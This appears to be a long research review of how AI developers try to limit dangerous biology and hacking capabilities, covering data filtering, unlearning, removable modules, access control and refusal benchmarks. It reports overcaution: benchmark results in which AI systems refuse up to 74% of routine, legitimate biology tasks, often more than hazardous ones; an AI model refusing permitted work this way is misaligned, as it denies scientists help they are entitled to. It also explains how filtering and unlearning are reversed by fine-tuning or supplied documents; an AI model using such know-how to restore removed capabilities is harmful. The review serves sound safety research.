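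The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering "uniquely durable" because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. But someone can still teach the model that capability through fine-tuning. The 300 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the models' training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They therefore claim that filtered models resist retraining, and they hope this resistance is enough to stop people with little data.

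They expect obtaining good data to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. That figure is a rough guide because it also covers writing the questions and work on subjects other than biology. Truly hazardous documents might be harder to collect than the papers in this study, but nobody has measured how much a poorer collection would weaken the retraining.

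Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge require more training to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and interrupted the training with steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. The result concerns ordinary medical knowledge in a small model, and making facts harder to relearn would not by itself stop a model from reading them in a document.

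### The same questions with and without the source

To test whether filtered models could use information from documents, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer and that non-experts would find hard, but trivial after reading the abstract. Every model took the test twice, once with only the questions and once with the relevant abstract alongside each question.

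The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Filtering had removed the facts but left most of the models' ability to use them.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the filtered models' small remaining disadvantage may mean that the best performance draws on both memory and the document. That would agree with Tighidet and colleagues' finding that models read better about familiar subjects. The gap might be larger for difficult material, since these questions required little more than finding a stated answer in a short text and are a weak test of reasoning. Working through a full paper, noticing that its method doesn't suit the task and choosing another would require much more background knowledge. A filtered model might do that badly even when given the right paper, but this study didn't test this.

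The test also gave models the right source, so they did not have to search for it. In Laurent and colleagues' work with figures and tables, scores fell sharply when models had to find the paper themselves. A model that lacks a subject's vocabulary may also write poor search queries. The scores with abstracts are therefore closer to an upper limit on the performance that search would restore on these questions.

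Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts how they process the subject, wherever the information comes from. Adding it to a filtered model therefore made up for filtering's weakness and improved resistance to some attacks that don't change the weights. No defence in the study withstood attacks that combined several methods.

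For an open-weight model, filtering is a lasting barrier to recall, but users can remove the circuit breaking that keeps the model from using dangerous documents in its context. A company that keeps its weights closed can also monitor what enters the context and could give the filtered-out material only to trusted users. It may have less need to filter, because a monitor that reliably stopped people from misusing documents should also stop them from misusing facts the model remembers. But monitors make mistakes, and a filtered model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal when they do.

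### Can't people search for themselves?

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the open-book weakness may matter less than it seems. They argue that a model that has to search for hazardous information probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same search tool without the model.

The argument works well for their own test. They designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so a filtered model that answers one from the abstract does nothing its user couldn't do. It works less well for tasks that take more than finding the right document. A person may not understand a paper, notice that it contradicts another, or be able to run the software it describes.

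Trials with people also count against the general argument that models only retrieve what people could find themselves. Everyone in the comparison groups could search the internet. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were much more accurate, and Anthropic found that biologists with Mythos Preview wrote better protocols. If the argument were right, these differences should have been small.

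But the trials don't refute the argument for filtered models, because they didn't test any. Some of the advantage may have come from recall, which filtering would reduce. One result supports the footnote. On the long virology task, where both groups received the key paper, novices with models did no better than novices without them. To measure what search restores, a trial would need to compare people using a filtered model, people using an unfiltered one, and people with only the internet.

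Removing easily found facts from training data prevents little. Filtering matters most for scattered or obscure facts, which a filtered model would also have the most trouble finding by search. The open-book result may therefore exaggerate how much search would undo the useful part of filtering. A test like VCT, whose answers are hard to find online, would measure this better than WMDP.

### Filtering in protein models

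Some biological models learn from proteins instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters, and can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers have already filtered viral data out of the training data for two well-known open models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

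Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured what such filtering achieves. They trained models with the ESM-2 architecture in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on a full public collection of proteins and others on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the collection.

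Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The larger models also became worse at ranking the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The researchers scored these rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model's order is exactly right and 0 when it is unrelated to the right order. At the largest size, filtering out all viral proteins lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124.

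Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because larger models can learn more from viral data. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

This is some evidence against the worry that large models will infer whatever a filter removes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and, according to Maiwald and colleagues, also found that filtering hurt larger models more. All these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and neither result concerns an agent with tools.

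Maiwald and colleagues cheaply restored the ability by fine-tuning the filtered models on the proteins they had removed, until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip, or $47 to $79 at the rental price they assumed. Restoring the ability to rank mutations cost less than restoring the ability to predict letters. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

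The cost estimate doesn't include finding and preparing the data. This matters little for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public. That availability may be the main difference from Deep Ignorance, where the hope is that an attacker would struggle to assemble suitable documents. Both filters are weak against someone who already has the data.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100, but the filtered language models had not fully caught up by the end of their fine-tuning. The estimate also assumes that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues report, on two chips, covered all four of their fine-tuning runs. If each run took that long, one run would cost about $170. Either way, computing costs would deter few people who had the skills and the documents.

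The researchers trained only one protein model for each combination of size and filter, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. For the largest model trained without any viral proteins, about three quarters of the lost skill at predicting letters came from a single family of viruses on which the unfiltered model was unusually good. The tests measure skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody has established how changes in these scores relate to the risk of harm.

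When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families. Training on other viruses did not make up for the missing data. Removing a narrow set of sequences can therefore have a narrow effect, which helps developers keep legitimate uses but misses any hazardous family they fail to identify.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing a skill

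O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering suits precise facts that appear in few documents, but not general tendencies, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. Hacking falls between the two because it uses specific techniques but also depends on understanding programs, which a model can learn from almost any code.

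The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, less capable of exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot noticed this skill improving as training progressed. The company traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the general programming tasks.

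Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the results in the Next Web article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
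| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Each model had up to three attempts at a task, which can hide part of a difference. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the single-attempt success rates would be about 54% without the cuts and 43% with them.

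The drop may be small because the skill rests mostly on general programming ability. The test favours this ability because the agent receives the program's source code and a hint about the flaw. The flaws were disclosed recently, so the model probably had few published solutions to remember. Much of the work is reading code, forming a plan and correcting it when it fails, all of which improve with ordinary programming practice. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Opus 5's skill at cyber tasks.

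The filter may also have been incomplete. Security knowledge is hard to separate from programming, since ordinary projects contain fixes for security flaws and discussions of what went wrong. Rathi and Radford point out that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. They cite an early language model that could produce some basic French, although its developers had tried to exclude the language.

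Moonshot also started from an already trained model, K3. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, and the cuts that Maier describes apply only to mid-training and reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro probably retained whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training data. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered all of their models' training data.

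Knowledge left over from K3 can't fully explain the result, because K3 itself solved only a third of the tasks. Later training added nearly 48 percentage points with filtering, compared with 57 without it. The gain that remained after filtering must have come from general programming practice, security material that the filter missed, or both. General practice seems more likely to be the main cause, since Moonshot had removed the obvious security material. But that practice may have helped the model use what K3 already knew about security, so the comparison can't show how well a model would do if it had never read about hacking.

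Giving both versions a closed-book test of security knowledge would help distinguish the explanations. If the released model could still recall most of the standard techniques, the filter had missed a lot of the security material. If it could recall few of them but could still exploit the flaws, a more thorough filter would probably achieve little without also damaging the model's programming ability.

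The practical effect on attackers depends on what else they can download. By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from about five points above DeepSeek's open model to about five points below it. On this test, the cuts were just large enough to meet Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do, but they would have done little to stop an attacker willing to use DeepSeek's model instead.

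## What does unlearning remove?

Developers have to filter data before training a model on it. If a trained model contains hazardous knowledge, its developer can retrain it from scratch or try unlearning, which needs far less computation because it only changes the existing weights.

Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024, partly as a test for unlearning, and introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) with it. Researchers still compare newer methods with RMU.

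### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model to push one layer's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction and make them unusually large, so that later layers can't process them properly. It also trains the model to keep that layer's activations on ordinary text close to what they were before fine-tuning.

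The fine-tuning minimises the average over tokens of

‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²,

where h is the activations in the model being changed and h₀ is those in the original. The random direction u stays fixed throughout, c sets how large the disrupted activations become, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that they needed to change only three layers.

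The hazardous text was the biology papers behind WMDP's questions and security material from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and security documents, but RMU worked better when the hazardous and ordinary text were very different, because training on related documents could teach the model the unwanted subject again. They did not train on the WMDP questions. They also left out chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

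| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU lowered all three models' scores on the public test to near the 25% expected from guessing, while their average scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only one or two points. Zephyr-7B also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which is hard to see in the MMLU average. Unlearning also affected answers to questions outside the public test. On 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld as too sensitive, Zephyr-7B scored about the same as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

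### What a low score afterwards proves

An unlearned model that fails a test may have lost the information, may still hold it in a suppressed form, or may be failing only because of the test's format. Similarly, if an apprentice in the bicycle shop used to diagnose chain faults and now fails a written test on them, the apprentice may have forgotten about chains, may remember but panic whenever someone mentions one, or may still be able to fix a chain but not cope with the answer sheet.

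MMLU also has four options per question, and RMU barely lowered those scores, so the model doesn't have a general problem with the format. It could still have a problem that appears only with hazardous questions. Li and colleagues scored WMDP by checking which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. If a virology question disrupts the model's processing, its choice of letter will be close to random, and it will score about 25% however much virology is stored in its weights.

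To look for suppressed knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack on one question from each subject. The attack got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

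Both results are weak evidence of removal. RMU is designed to scramble activations, so a failed probe of those activations may reveal little about what the weights still store. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes fail on RMU models even though people have extracted hazardous information from those models with hand-written prompts. The gibberish is also suspicious, because a model that had never been trained on virology would probably give a fluent wrong answer.

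The problem extends beyond RMU. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning in AI agents, researchers who remove knowledge by changing a model's weights generally assume that a question-and-answer test is enough to reveal what knowledge remains.

### Removed or only suppressed?

Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the other year been correct. In symbols,

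I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate this in practice, Deeb and Roger tried to get unlearned models to answer questions again without giving them the answers. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, so any success beyond guessing had to come from information still in the weights. They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, using facts that included the years of historical events and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. For facts learned in the original training, they could recover at least 88% of the earlier accuracy after every method. They conclude that most of the information was hidden rather than removed.

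The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If a model first scored 60% on a four-option test, recovering 88% of that would bring it to about 53%. A model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing, so the model has recovered (53 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 80%, of its original above-chance score.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that when a model reads hazardous text, RMU adds "junk" to its activations that makes it incoherent. Removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence and brought back a significant proportion of its hazardous knowledge. Some knowledge stayed inaccessible, so RMU also has a deeper effect.

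The strongest recent evidence against unlearning comes from further training on unrelated data, not from an attack. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied nine unlearning methods to three current open-weight models. They then trained each model that was still usable on 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers, with the life-science parts removed. RMU had cut Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, but this training brought it back up to 78.3%. The training data is unlikely to have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have still been in the weights. A company that customised the model for an unrelated purpose could undo the unlearning without knowing it.

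Unlearning withstood further training better in cybersecurity. On Gemma 4, RMU lowered the score from 50.8% to 26.8%, and the same further training raised it only to 35.7%, leaving nearly two thirds of the reduction in place.

Unlearning may be most useful as a first step before distillation, which means training a new model to imitate another model's outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes distilling an unlearned model into a new one that starts from random weights. The new model starts without the unwanted knowledge, and little of what the unlearned model suppresses appears in the outputs it imitates. The study compares how quickly distilled models, models that were only unlearned, and models trained on filtered data learn the missing knowledge.

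Unlearning's main advantage is that it takes little compute. Distillation loses this advantage because the new models went through as many training updates as the originals. The experiments removed Korean and arithmetic, which are much easier to separate from other knowledge than hazardous biology is.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even if unlearning removes knowledge perfectly, a user can put it back by including it in the prompt. They imagine a developer who removes all knowledge of tigers from a model. The model still knows what cats and stripes are, because it needs those ideas to discuss house cats and zebras. If a user describes a big, striped cat and gives it a name, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the underlying ideas as well would damage the model's knowledge of permitted subjects.

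Unlearning can at best leave a model as if it had never seen the forbidden material, so the argument applies equally to data filtering. Shumailov and colleagues present the argument with examples instead of measurements, but O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test of filtered models later supported it.

Some methods seem to be exceptions to Shumailov and colleagues' claim that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse. In the same open-book test, models with circuit breaking did badly even when given the answer. RMU disrupts activations in a similar way, so it may have the same effect. A method that only suppresses knowledge can therefore stop a model from using a dangerous document for as long as the suppression lasts, whereas a method that truly removes facts leaves the model able to read about them.

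The argument matters most when a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, such as help with weapons development. Removing facts doesn't achieve this if the user, or an agent's search tool, can supply them and the model can work out the rest. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, though they expect these filters to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

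They explicitly exclude privacy, which researchers first developed unlearning to protect, from their argument. If a company deletes someone's medical record from a model, a stranger who pastes that record into the prompt has learned nothing from the model. For the same reason, removing hazardous facts can still reduce uplift for people who don't have those facts and can't find them. That benefit depends on the facts being gone from the model, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that they usually aren't.

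### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Unlearning is difficult partly because a model spreads what it learns across weights it also uses for other tasks. Developers can instead try to confine hazardous knowledge to particular weights during training, then delete those weights.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this. In ordinary training, each document produces a small correction, called a gradient, for every weight in the model. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these corrections, so that documents on the unwanted subject mainly change extra units that the researchers added. After training, the researchers delete those units and briefly retrain the model on ordinary text to repair any damage.

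Both this method and filtering need labels that identify hazardous documents, but this method handles missing labels better. Once the removable part of the model is good at a subject, the model tends to use that part for unlabelled documents on the same subject, and most of what it learns from them ends up there too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one place in the model, and related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with that place as well. In another, they trained a small model on children's stories and labelled only part of the data, and routing removed the unwanted subject better than filtering did.

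In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much unwanted knowledge a model learns outside its removable part. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the rest of the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

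They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and confined biology to a small part of each layer. For the same performance on general subjects, this removed more biology than filtering out biology articles, even when the filter also covered medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed roughly 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same as with the broader filter, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU.

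These models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text about biology. The researchers expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to knowledge supplied in the prompt.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects by giving a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With complete labels, switching off a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the labels were missing, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data.

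Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million. Even this mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method that Roland and colleagues included for comparison. They don't know how well the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and they warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

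All three methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues designed REX for models that already exist. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that the router uses most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Further training concentrates the hazardous knowledge in the new experts. The researchers then delete them and use a light round of RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

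The table shows WMDP biology scores before and after the training on general instructions.

| Model | Original | With RMU | With REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

REX kept more of its effect on every model, but it also removed more general knowledge. On Qwen3.5, it lowered the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, while RMU left it unchanged. Most of the loss was in biology and health.

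The weaker result on Intern-S2 may come from the clean-up step, RMU. Deleting the new experts lowered that model's biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. If RMU mostly suppresses knowledge, much of the score lost in that step should return.

The comparison also favours REX because its models still had their removable experts during the training on general instructions. The experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge the models picked up, and the researchers removed the experts afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so anything the model relearns has to go into the remaining weights. The scores in the table therefore show that a developer can continue training a model without bringing the knowledge back, but not how well the released model would resist retraining by someone else.

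## What can access control do that removing knowledge cannot?

Filtering, unlearning and removable parameters all act on what a model knows, but some uplift may come from skills it also needs for ordinary work. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to exploit software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If they are right, there is no particular set of documents to delete, and anything that weakened the skill would probably also make the model less useful to defenders.

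Distillation, which trains a new model on a leading model's outputs, provides more evidence that dangerous capability can spread without dangerous facts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the company's own finding that the new model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when those outputs contain little about either subject. The new model may already have had the relevant facts and gained only the reasoning to use them.

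A developer can control who may use a model, which tools and data the model can reach, and what it will answer. If the developer refuses a request, the user doesn't get the model's stored facts, reasoning or tools, so the developer doesn't need to know which of them would have provided the uplift. But access control stops working once someone else has the weights, and it requires the developer to distinguish dangerous users or requests from legitimate ones.

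### Releasing a model to defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a group it had formed to find and fix flaws in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the members, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project.

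The restriction was meant to give defenders access first, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but they think attackers could gain more in the short term if companies release the models carelessly. Removing knowledge can't give defenders this head start, because it weakens the model for both sides.

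Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the release with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator, over fears of disinformation and spam. People later adjusted to much stronger models, and the article says Anthropic's approach has "elements of a publicity stunt". The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in software that people were using. A justified precaution can also bring a company publicity.

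OpenAI took a similar approach in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

### The same model with different safeguards

A company can also offer one model to different people on different terms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards reduced average performance only slightly.

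Access control hinders biologists much more. Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a classifier detects a restricted request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reduced these switches by about 85%, mostly to help people with health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

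Switching a user from Fable 5 to Opus 5 restricts the ability they can draw on, rather than specific facts. Opus 5 may know much of the same biology, but it is worse at using that knowledge on hard problems. Filtering and unlearning can't treat users differently, because they change the model for everyone.

Researchers who need more can apply for vetted access. Anthropic has one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. OpenAI offers its life-sciences model through a similar programme. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the programme opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September. For its general models, OpenAI asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

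Eligibility rules can exclude people with good reasons for access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, which could rule out an independent researcher. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate work.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a more precise system, in which a classifier would check each answer against categories of sensitive content. The model would refuse requests in a grey zone by default, but users could unlock a category by completing the verification it requires. A vaccine researcher might then get help with one group of laboratory methods without gaining access to everything else.

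### Lending the missing documents to trusted users

A developer could also combine access control with filtering by training a model without hazardous documents, keeping those documents in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues' test with paper abstracts suggests this could work, because their filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when given the text.

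But a filtered model might still struggle to use a database of full papers. Restricting access to the database would also protect only the documents in it, and the public version of the model could still reason about anything a user found elsewhere.

The developer would have to stop trusted users from copying the documents or passing on what they learned. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes a possible arrangement for data used to train biological models. In a trusted research environment, approved users bring their code to the data, work on isolated computers and take away only results that pass a risk check. Agreements restrict them to projects in the public interest. Nobody may export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, since the weights could contain some of that information.

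### Withholding a discovery

No filter can remove a fact that nobody has written down. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The models' training data presumably contained the mathematics behind the discoveries, but deleting it would also have removed a great deal of useful knowledge.

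The companies instead restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both are also strengthening safeguards against requests for help breaking common cryptographic methods, including on models they use only internally.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened a digital signature scheme and another on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, which may explain why the company was willing to publish them.

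Secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. The joint statement notes that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and supports a faster move to newer cryptographic standards without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected moving their own systems to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. As with Project Glasswing, the restriction is useful mainly if people fix the weaknesses while it is in place.

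### What refusals cost legitimate users

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current AI systems distinguish legitimate biology from dangerous requests. The researchers wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research, including one that resembles work on antivenom. They also wrote 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard, which an agent could recognise only by analysing the biology. They ran each of 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task.

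The 16 combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated (0.91), so the stricter combinations were mostly more cautious about everything rather than better at recognising danger.

Most refusals came from the model provider's filter, before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters respond more to the wording of a request than to the underlying biology. When they asked agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% before. This improvement is uncertain because the filters left few runs in which a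 model could use its own judgement.

The 74% is not an error rate, since Wintermute and colleagues accept that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine work. Systems refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones partly because many routine tasks contain language associated with risk, while the researchers wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. Still, the results show that a biologist in a sensitive field could lose a model's help with most of a project.

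*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found a milder trade-off. It tested 52 models on 398 requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that it should answer. The share correctly refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the permitted requests, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The permitted requests it refused were mostly harmless questions about risky subjects rather than about general biology.

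BioTIER tests one question at a time, whereas a safeguard can interrupt an agent at any step of a longer task. If each step of a ten-step task had an independent 5% chance of being refused, about 40% of tasks would fail. The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are also closer to sensitive research than many of BioTIER's permitted questions.

Marshall and colleagues tested four models again in July 2026, a few weeks after the first test.

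| Model | Dangerous requests refused, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Each model's answer rate on permitted requests changed by no more than about two percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore became much safer by this measure with little effect on legitimate users. The increase came with a new filter outside the model, so a company can change what people get from a model without retraining it. But the drops for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 show that this protection can also weaken within weeks. Strong refusal is still uncommon. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's score of 64.6% was enough for second place among 13 models.

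Adding safeguards doesn't always make a system more selective. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested adding further checks to a provider's own safeguards. The checks lowered selectivity by 4.3 points in one pass and didn't change it in the other. The study also couldn't rule out that the safeguards were restricting about half of comparable harmless requests in one pass and two fifths in the other.

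Even if a model recognized every dangerous subject, the right response would still depend on who is asking. Of BioTIER's 398 dangerous requests, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, and Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should have access to the answers. Sonnet 4.6 answered only about 14 of the 398, so it must have refused about 135 or more of those 149. Refusing this often is close to ideal for the general public, but it would also deny verified scientists about nine in ten of the answers they should have access to.

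Neither benchmark measures how much harm a refusal prevents. BioTIER counts any substantive response as an answer, even if it is wrong, and doesn't test what people could do with it. *RefusalBench* (2026), another comparison of refusals in biology, calls it an open question whether cautious filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly obstruct legitimate research.

### Are novices the only concern?

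Anthropic designed its earlier biological safeguards mostly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. But its September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases involving working scientists who had gained access from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Some had concealed the purpose of their research. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

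These scientists used Claude for much more than looking up facts. One spent several weeks using it to plan experiments and analyse data on a virus with pandemic potential. Another had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans, in about an hour. Claude's knowledge of the literature helped with some of this work, but the scientists could have read the papers themselves. Claude could still have given much of this help if those papers had been filtered out of its training data.

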